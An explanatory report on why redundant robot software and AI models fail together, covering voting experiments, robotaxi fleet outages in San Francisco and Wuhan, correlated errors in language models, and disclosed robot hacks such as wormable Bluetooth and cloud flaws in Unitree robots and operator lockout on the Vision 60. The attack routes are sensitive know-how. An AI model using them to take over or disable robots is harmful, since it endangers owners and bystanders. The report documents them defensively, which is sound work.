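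Two computers that disagree can trigger an alarm, but the comparison does not show which one is right. With three, the robot can use a majority vote. If a flipped bit changes one computer's joint angle from 20 degrees to 183.84 while the other two still calculate 20, the robot discards the odd value and keeps working, without having to diagnose the error.

However, the vote only checks whether the computers agree. If a programming mistake makes all three calculate 183.84 degrees, the vote accepts the wrong result. The same happens if their program is correct but they all read the same stuck sensor. Separate sensors would solve that problem, but the computers would still share any mistake in how they use the measurements.

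When identical copies make the same error, the robot needs something different to check them against. This could be a physical limit, such as the highest torque the shoulder should ever need, or a program that another team wrote, though different teams can make the same mistakes.

Comparing two copies is harder still with AI models, because many generative models choose partly at random. Two identical copies can therefore produce different movements from the same camera image. One might take the kettle around the left side of the table and the other around the right. Both routes are fine, but a strict comparison would raise an alarm, and averaging the two would send the robot into the table. The designer can give both copies the same random numbers, but then they will normally make the same mistakes too.

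Letting each copy make its own random choices is not a dependable safeguard either. If the model handles a full kettle correctly nine times out of ten, a second attempt may well differ from a bad first one, which could serve as a warning. But if the model's training data contained no full kettles, it may choose an unsafe speed almost every time. The copies are therefore most likely to agree on the mistakes that the model makes most consistently.

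### One release in thousands of robots

The same problem arises between robots, because a fleet of 10,000 humanoids may contain 10,000 copies of one mistake.

Suppose each of those robots has a probability of 0.001 of stopping on any given day. If the causes are independent random faults, about ten robots stop each day, and more than 20 stop on only about one day in 600. The maker can plan for this with a small repair team. If a shared software fault instead stops the whole fleet on one day in a thousand, the long-run average is still ten robots a day. That average does not show that the repair team will have nothing to do for 999 days and then have 10,000 robots to deal with at once.

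Most software faults do not stop every robot at the same moment, because each robot encounters different situations. A fault that appears only with a full kettle may show up in one kitchen on Monday and in another in March. In December 2025, for example, the US driverless taxi (robotaxi) operator Waymo filed a recall report with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, for 3,067 vehicles that might drive past a stopped school bus. The recall covered the software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, but it had no visible effect until a vehicle met a stopped school bus.

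A second report to NHTSA, from June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive into closed freeway construction zones, again with an estimated 100% affected. A mechanical recall often involves a bad batch of parts, and many of the recalled vehicles turn out to be sound. A software fault is present in every vehicle running that software, but one corrected release can fix the whole fleet.

A whole fleet fails at once when something triggers the fault in every robot. The trigger might be a date, a bad update, the loss of a server that all the robots depend on, or an attack that spreads from robot to robot. Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few robots first, but this does not help if the trigger comes months later.

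### San Francisco, December 2025

Robotaxis are the clearest public example of many machines reacting to the same event. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge in requests and a backlog of vehicles waiting for an answer.

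Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended service. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

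The company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. Not all were at dark signals, because the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. In more than 96% of cases, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. That leaves about 60 stops, which agrees with the 63 manual retrievals that the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA (2026), reported after a city hearing. The authority also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so this figure is probably the number of stops mistaken for the number of vehicles.

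The robotaxis caused traffic jams, and according to SFCTA, at least three of them also hindered the emergency services. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic, so the total duration is unknown. It also declined to say how many remote operators it had for each vehicle.

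An invented example shows how such a backlog can build up. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most vehicles wait only briefly. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 vehicles every minute, and after ten minutes 200 are waiting. A service can therefore work for years and then break down within minutes if requests start to arrive faster than the assistants can answer them.

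Each vehicle followed a cautious rule that worked well if only a few vehicles asked for help at a time, so the problem could occur without any vehicle having a broken part or a crashed program. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell vehicles that an area has lost power.

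Another difficulty, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, was that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular vehicles first to free the rest. This is hard if the software and the remote assistants treat each vehicle separately.

### Wuhan, March 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan, China, was more abrupt, and its cause is less certain. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said 100 or more vehicles had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The outage lasted about two hours, according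 to Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (2026).

Some of the vehicles stood in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

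Police said they suspected a system failure. Messages inside the cars mentioned a network issue, and a professor at Tongji University told Wang that a breakdown in communication was likely. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days later, states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a rule that made them stop where they were, but it cites no official finding. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A bad software release is therefore possible, but there is no public evidence for one.

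Apollo Go had more than 1,000 vehicles in Wuhan, so roughly one in ten stopped. The fault may have affected only one group of vehicles or one part of the network. Alternatively, many of the others may have been parked, but no source gives the number on the road that evening.

If the commentary's explanation is right, the cars, like Ariane, responded to a shared failure in a way better suited to an isolated one. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses its connection, because traffic can usually get around it and a technician can collect it. It works much less well when a hundred cars lose their connection together. According to ifeng, one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the car's emergency button and telephone did not bring effective help.

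Apollo Go suspended its service throughout the city the next day. FintecDaily reports that service began to return in August in a few outlying districts. Meanwhile, officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard for automated driving. ifeng reports that the standard would require a vehicle's onboard system to find a reasonable course of action when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

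Humanoids that depend on a remote server could stop in the same way. A robot that loses its connection while carrying a tray can usually stand still until someone fetches it. In a park with hundreds of robots, an operator would need enough staff to reach all of them, including any stopped on a staircase or in front of an emergency exit.

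## Do differently written programs or differently trained models fail independently?

A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so a robot maker could instead ask separate teams to write their own versions. The teams would work from the same specification, the document that sets out what the program must do, without seeing each other's code. With three versions, a majority vote could override a mistake that only one team made. Engineers call this approach N-version or multi-version programming.

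The value of using different versions depends on how often they fail on the same input. For separately written programs, the share of failures that hit both units (beta) could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The students wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 yes-or-no results.

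Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The tests differed between programs because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson wanted to count. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for an input differed or if the program hit an error, such as taking the square root of a negative number.

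Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. On average, a program failed on about 700 inputs in a million.

But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, puts the expected number at about 127 if the versions had failed independently. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above that, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

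Programs from both universities shared the same faults, so contact between classmates does not explain the overlap. Some of these faults came from the same gap in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, so some borderline cases came out wrong. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees.

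### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless form of it. They considered a class project with 200 acceptance tests poor evidence about professional work under strict rules for isolation, communication and testing. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

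Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because voting compares results, and two different faults can produce wrong results for the same input. Many of the joint failures in their experiment happened this way. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures were statistically independent.

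The two sides also disagreed about the specifications. Avizienis thought Knight and Leveson's six-page specification was a sign that the problem was small and left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that they had deliberately left out how to solve the problem, and that UCLA's 64-page specification made the programs more alike by prescribing algorithms.

The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a program from four universities. The teams used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in the analysis. This experiment also led to the rejection of the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, so it is hard to blame the original result on careless methods.

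However, all these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554 lines. They accepted that professionals might produce different results, but saw no reason to expect fewer shared failures. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student with no professional experience.

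They found that separate versions of this program did not fail independently, so engineers who multiply the versions' failure rates may greatly overestimate reliability. This result is often read too broadly, and they did not conclude that having the versions vote is useless.

### Why separate work leads to shared failures

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows mathematically that if some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even when the teams work entirely separately.

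Let θ(x) be the probability that a version by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. For a walking robot, θ might be close to zero on a dry floor and much higher on a wet ramp. The probability that one version fails on a random input is E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs the robot encounters.

Now take two versions by separate teams. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because neither team influenced the other. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives:

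P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability under independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, while on the remaining, difficult 1% each version fails with probability 0.1. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, which is a hundred times the 0.000001 that independence would give. The first version fails only on difficult inputs, so when it fails, the probability that the second also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1. In this example, beta is about 10%.

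The table compares this case with three others. In all four, a single version fails on an average of 1,000 inputs in a million, and the cases differ only in how concentrated the failures are.

| Difficult inputs per million | Probability that a version fails on each | Both of two versions fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (all equally difficult) | 0.001 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 280 |
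| 2,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.8 | 800 | 1,120 |

In the third row, a vote of three versions is no better than one version. In the fourth, it is worse, because most teams' versions get the difficult inputs wrong and outvote the rest. Adding more versions would make the vote even worse.

Even in less extreme cases, the number of versions needed can rise sharply. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs with an average failure probability of 0.0002, in which even the hardest inputs cause only one version in ten to fail. A designer would need 17 versions to reduce the probability of a wrong majority below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

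The formula explains the shared failures, but a robot maker cannot use it to predict them. To estimate θ for a wet ramp, the maker would have to test many separately written controllers on it.

### Choosing different methods on purpose

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cases where a manager requires separate teams to use different methods, rather than leaving their differences to chance. One team might write a balance controller from the equations of motion, while another trains a neural network on recorded human movement. The equations may be least accurate on a soft carpet, and the network may fail in postures missing from its training data.

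Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the probability of a joint failure becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two versions can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

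In the earlier example, each method had 10,000 difficult inputs in a million. If these are the same for both methods, the versions fail together on 100 inputs on average. If half are the same, they fail together on 50, and if none are, they never fail together. Independent failures would give one joint failure, so the methods would have to share fewer than 100 difficult inputs to do better than independence.

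Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify such a claim for a real system. When Littlewood and Miller applied the model to Knight and Leveson's data, they found a positive correlation. They found a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call that case rather contrived. Different methods can still be useful without doing better than independence. If either of two versions can do the job alone and the methods are equally reliable, using different methods gives fewer joint failures, on average, than using one method twice.

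This advantage does not always hold in a majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues note that three versions made with different methods can do worse in a vote than three made with one method, even if all the versions are equally reliable on average. This can happen when the methods have different difficult inputs but each pair shares some, because any of those shared inputs can produce a wrong majority. A second method may also be so much less reliable than the first that its extra failures outweigh the benefit of using a different method.

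### Programs written by AI

Cost used to be one of the main obstacles to multi-version programming because each version needed its own team. AI models now write programs cheaply, and a maker can choose models from several companies. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test programs by themselves. Working from the original specification, 23 models from several companies tried to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed 200 acceptance tests.

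On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The ratio is 3.7, compared with about ten for the students' programs, but it understates the overlap because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, raised the expected number. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. These 121 pairs included programs in different languages and by different agents.

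Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. This mistake gives the same wrong result in Python and in Rust. The two circles differ greatly in size when the points form a long, flat triangle. If two points are 10 centimetres apart and the third lies 1 centimetre to the side of their midpoint, the smallest circle has a radius of 5 centimetres, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13 centimetres.

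In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks. They asked 12 language models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. They chose problems of intermediate difficulty because problems that nearly every model solves or fails reveal little about diversity. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, a single program passed all the remaining tests for a problem in 88% of cases, compared with 90% for a vote of three programs and 91% for a vote of five.

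Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% and 44%, respectively, of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, this fell below 30%. Two thirds of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, rising to 72% for extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted number. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. A maker who wants diverse programs should therefore use different models rather than only varying the prompt.

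### AI models that make the same mistakes

A creative robot also depends on an AI model while it works, so a maker might install two differently trained models and compare their decisions. The best measurements of how often such models make the same mistakes come from question-answering tests of language models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two sets of multiple-choice answers. In the first, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. In the second, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and the figures were 60% and 33%.

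Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. Even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities, more accurate models made more similar errors. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may be less likely to catch those that remain. Part of this agreement could be an artefact, because if the official answer is wrong, good models that give the right answer are counted as making the same error.

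Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. But they compared which tests the programs failed, while Kim and colleagues compared which wrong answers the models chose. It is therefore uncertain whether errors will become more or less alike as models improve.

A majority vote can even do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't show which model that is.

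None of these studies tested models that steer robots. Such models output continuous movements instead of choosing one of four answers, so the percentages do not apply directly to them. The reasons for shared errors probably do apply, because developers commonly start from similar pretrained models and public collections of robot demonstrations. A gap in those collections, such as a lack of demonstrations with full kettles, can affect models with different architectures from different companies.

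The studies also did not test whether an attack built for one robot's model works on another. An altered picture that misleads one image classifier often misleads others, so a robot maker should not assume that a second vision model would resist the same picture.

### What diversity buys, and at what cost

Despite the shared failures, voting reduced the average failure rate in all three large experiments that measured it. The table gives failures per million inputs. The last column is an estimate based on the failure rates of the single versions.

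| Experiment | One version | Majority of three | Majority of three under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 40 | About 1 |
| NASA, 20 versions | 6,000 | 200 | Roughly 100 |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | About 0.3 |

The improvement was about 18-fold among the students' programs, 30-fold in the NASA experiment and threefold among the programs written by AI. In the AI experiment, the vote removed isolated mistakes but left the shared mistake. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed on 416 inputs on average, and the worst group failed on 419.

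An average improvement may not hold for a particular robot. Some groups of three in Knight and Leveson's experiment were less reliable than some single programs. The maker would have to test the installed combination, which quickly becomes impractical as the required reliability rises. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers need about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. For one in a million, the same calculation gives 4.6 million trials. Testing each version to one in 1,000 and multiplying the probabilities would take fewer trials, but this is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

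Writing the code is also only part of the cost. Even if AI writes a second program almost for free, someone still has to check and maintain every version, write a specification clear enough for all the teams, and design the mechanism that compares the results. A second vision-language-action model also needs its own training, and the robot needs enough computing power to run both models in time.

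Aircraft makers have reached different conclusions about whether diversity is worth this effort. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used differently written programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

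Mistakes in the requirements are a serious weakness of multi-version programming, because every team works from the same requirements. If a robot's specification sets the permitted arm speed without considering children, three correct programs will all allow the same dangerous speed. Diverse software does not help against a shared faulty sensor either. The maker would therefore also need a separate review of the requirements and a second sensor, preferably one that works on a different physical principle. A simple safety channel that limits speed and force is another form of diversity, because it does a different and much easier job than the main software.

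Two differently written programs can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red, and an Airbus A310 wing-flap control system that disconnected itself, if the two programs in the system disagreed. Trains can wait at a red signal, and the aircraft could land using backup procedures. A humanoid in mid-step cannot pause if its two balance controllers disagree, so it must follow one of them within milliseconds, even if that one is wrong.

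## How are robots hacked, and how far can one intrusion spread?

A mistake shared by every copy of the software also matters for security, because an attack that works on one robot should work on every robot of that model.

Intruders usually aim for root access, or full control over a computer, including the power to change its software. If that computer runs the robot's cameras, microphones and movement, intruders can watch and listen, send commands to the joints and remove speed limits set in software. They can also lock the owner out by changing the passwords or switching off the program that receives the owner's commands. They can keep this control by installing a program that starts whenever the robot restarts.

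Even with root access, an intruder cannot make the motors deliver more torque than their design allows, and a safety channel on separate hardware keeps working if the intruder cannot reach it. Making a humanoid walk up to someone and strike them would also take some skill in robotics. But an intruder without that skill can still cause harm, for example by making the robot fall.

### Five ways in

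The first way to hack a robot is through its wireless setup. A new robot does not have the password for its owner's Wi-Fi, so the owner's phone usually sends it over Bluetooth. The robot must accept this message from an unfamiliar device. If it does not check the sender or the contents, a stranger may be able to make it run their own program. The stranger has to be within Bluetooth range, for example in the next flat or among the visitors to a shop. On the humanoids described below, this method gave root access, and with it access to the cameras, control of movement and the ability to lock out the owner.

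Attackers can also get into a robot through the companion app on the owner's phone. Anyone can alter a copy of an app, so a robot is poorly protected if it relies on the app to send only permitted commands. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws that Laflamme and a colleague found in the Go2, a robot dog made by Unitree. They exploited one by changing data that the app had stored on the phone, which made the robot run their program. They tied the program to a button on the remote control, so it survived a restart. The next person to press that button, perhaps the owner, would have started the program without knowing.

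Many robots also stay connected to the maker's cloud servers, which handle remote control, voice and updates. These servers must check which account may command which robot. If that check fails, one customer can access another customer's robot from anywhere in the world. The intruder may not need root access on the robot, because the servers may already be able to access the camera and steer the robot.

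Inside the robot, several computers exchange messages over an internal network. Designers often assumed that only the robot's own parts would connect to it, so they let any device on the network send commands. Laflamme's other Go2 flaw was of this kind and gave root access without a login. About a third of the publications that Surve and colleagues reviewed dealt with the software that carries such messages.

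Factory robot arms have a similar weakness. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* describes a flaw in the operating software of Universal Robots' arms that let attackers run commands over the network without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. If a factory does not separate its networks, someone who takes over an office computer may be able to reach the arms.

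Software updates are potentially the most powerful route, because an update can replace any program on the robot. Someone who controlled the update service could gain root access to every robot that installed a false update, unless the robots check a digital signature that the intruder cannot forge. There is little public evidence of this route being used on humanoids. The security researchers who examined Unitree's G1 humanoid in 2025 listed it as a possibility but did not test it.

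### Unitree's G1 from 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) lists the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs as affected. The robots did not properly check the contents of setup messages, so anyone in Bluetooth range could gain root access.

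Unitree had encrypted these messages with the same key on every robot, so anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it on all the others. The encryption therefore gave almost no protection. The flaw was also wormable, meaning that a compromised robot could have used its own Bluetooth transmitter to compromise others in range without human help.

The same paper summarises a wider assessment of the G1 by Alias Robotics, a security company. The assessment recommends defending robots with AI security agents. Alias Robotics develops such an agent, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

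Alias Robotics took a G1 apart, examined its software and recorded its network traffic. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two outside servers. During a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, it sent a status report every 300 seconds. The reports contained the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running programs. The robot did not notify its user or ask for consent, which the researchers consider a potential breach of European data protection law.

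The evidence that the G1 sends out sound and pictures is weaker. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) states in its summary that the data sent to outside servers include audio and video. But in the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find programs that pass sound and camera images around inside the robot, and software for streaming video to a cloud service, so the robot appears able to transmit a conversation.

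The paper gives a data rate of about 1.03 million bits per second for the connection that carried the reports. That is more than 8,000 times the average rate of the reports themselves, since 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds is only about 120 bits per second. The reason for the difference is unclear. The higher figure may describe a short burst, or the connection may have carried other data that the researchers did not decode.

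Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. When they compare it with the industry average, they credit it with having no secret keys built into its software, which contradicts their finding about the shared key. If their overall judgement is right, many other robots are probably easier to break into.

On 27 August 2026, Laflamme published two new routes to root access on the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. The public catalogue of software flaws lists them as CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that one route uses a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi, while the other combines Bluetooth with Unitree's cloud. Both require the attacker to be close to the robot.

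Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the G1 accepted Bluetooth setup messages from anyone nearby, and that a Unitree server gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree had apparently stopped using one key for every robot, but this flaw undid much of the benefit.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its server in July 2026, before Laflamme published his account. Because the change is on the server, it protects every robot at once, including those whose owners never install updates. It probably does not block attacks through the cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi, which do not depend on the cloud.

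According to Laflamme, Unitree also released new firmware, the software built into the robot, on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but he has not checked this himself. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) also describes the fixed versions as unverified. RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own program on someone else's machine. Owners with the latest firmware are probably safer, but no independent test has confirmed this.

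### Spread from robot to robot

Laflamme also calls the 2026 attack wormable. His test on two robots in one room showed that a compromised G1 can pass the attack to another, but it did not show how far an outbreak would spread.

A simple model from epidemiology shows what that would depend on. Let R be the average number of other robots that each compromised robot takes over before someone cleans it. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the average total, including the first robot, is:

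1 / (1 − R)

Suppose G1s in private homes seldom come near each other, so that R is 0.2. One intrusion then compromises an average of 1.25 robots. In an amusement park where dozens of robots work side by side, R might be 5. The first robot would compromise five others, those five would compromise 25 more, and after four rounds the total would be 781. In a park with 1,000 robots, the growth would slow before then because many robots in range would already be compromised.

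In the same model, if a fraction p of the robots have a working fix, R falls to 5 × (1 − p). The park would therefore have to protect more than 80% of its robots to bring R below 1. Updating half of them would slow the outbreak but not stop it.

These values of R are invented, and nobody has published a measurement for humanoids. Walls, switched-off robots and differences in firmware would lower R. Robots that walk around would raise it by coming into range of more machines. Only tens of thousands of humanoids are in use worldwide, and they come from many makers, so most G1s probably have few others nearby. The exceptions are G1s in places that keep many together, such as laboratories, rental companies and shows.

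### Exposure through the cloud

A flaw in the maker's cloud can expose a whole fleet without the intrusion spreading from robot to robot. In 2026, a researcher known as tokay0 found such a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Each vacuum connected to the cloud using a digital certificate, an electronic identity card. The certificate should have given access only to that vacuum, but it also let its holder send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region, the group of data centres that served them.

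The researcher bought two Shark vacuums and used the first one's certificate to control the second. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera feed, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those machines sent a reply linked to the command feature. This indicates how many machines he might have been able to control, but he did not take them over. Shark's maker fixed the flaw on its servers by 20 July, so owners did not have to do anything.

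In October 2026, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported on The Verge's investigation of a maker of small talking robots. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations, about 190 per robot, from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet. TechSpot also describes the fleet as open to remote takeover.

A toy or a robot vacuum can do little physical damage, but a similar mistake by the maker of a humanoid could let a stranger remotely control thousands of arms and legs.

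The flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 affect far fewer machines at a time, but they show how an intruder can take control from the operator. The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory published on 27 July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, covers three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app.

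Modern Robotics & A.I. explains the effects of the three flaws. The first let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control page without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop. The second let an altered app join a session unnoticed alongside the real operator. The third let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. According to the advisory, no solution had been reported.

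An intruder who can trigger a robot's emergency stop can interrupt its work. If the robot is a humanoid, the intruder could also make it fall at a moment they choose.

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Where the attacker has to be | How far one intrusion could reach | What the attacker could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, Bluetooth route of 2026 | In Bluetooth range | The next vulnerable G1 in range, and perhaps others after it | Root access, including movement, cameras and speakers |
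| Shark vacuums | Anywhere with an internet connection | Other vacuums in the same cloud region | Remote control, and on some models the camera, map and Wi-Fi password |
| Energize Lab | Anywhere with an internet connection | Apparently the whole active fleet | Conversations and, according to TechSpot, control |
| Vision 60 | On the robot's local network | The robot on that network | Cameras, steering and emergency stop, with the operator locked out |

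Cloud flaws affect the most robots, but the maker can often fix them for everyone at once. A flaw in the robot itself usually affects fewer machines, but it may remain for years in those whose owners don't update them. The G1's Bluetooth route combined the two kinds of flaw, because it needed both a nearby attacker and a mistake on Unitree's server. Fixing the server should have been enough to block it.

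### What counts of flaws measure

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the large hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group states on *robotichackingcommunity*, its page on the hacking-contest site CTFtime, that researchers from the security company VicOne organise its activities. The figures below come from Modern Robotics & A.I., a small trade site, and cover data up to 16 November.

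Of 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) described flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby, for example through Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably required the attacker to already have some access to the machine's software, such as a user account. The records also include drones and AI software, so the 79.1% does not describe robots alone. It also does not mean that an attacker could use all 897 flaws over the internet.

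The group published separate results for 255 records that concern robots specifically:

- 167 (65.5%) described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login and without any action by the user;
- 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software;
- 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement.

A flaw with no confirmed fix on record may still have been fixed, because some makers correct flaws without announcing it. A cloud service, for example, can be fixed overnight. The physical safety figure is the group's own analysis of what might happen, not a count of injuries or attacks.

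These numbers show what kinds of flaws researchers have found, but not how often attackers use them. Calculating a rate of attack requires the number of attacks and the number of robots in use over a given period, and the database has neither figure.

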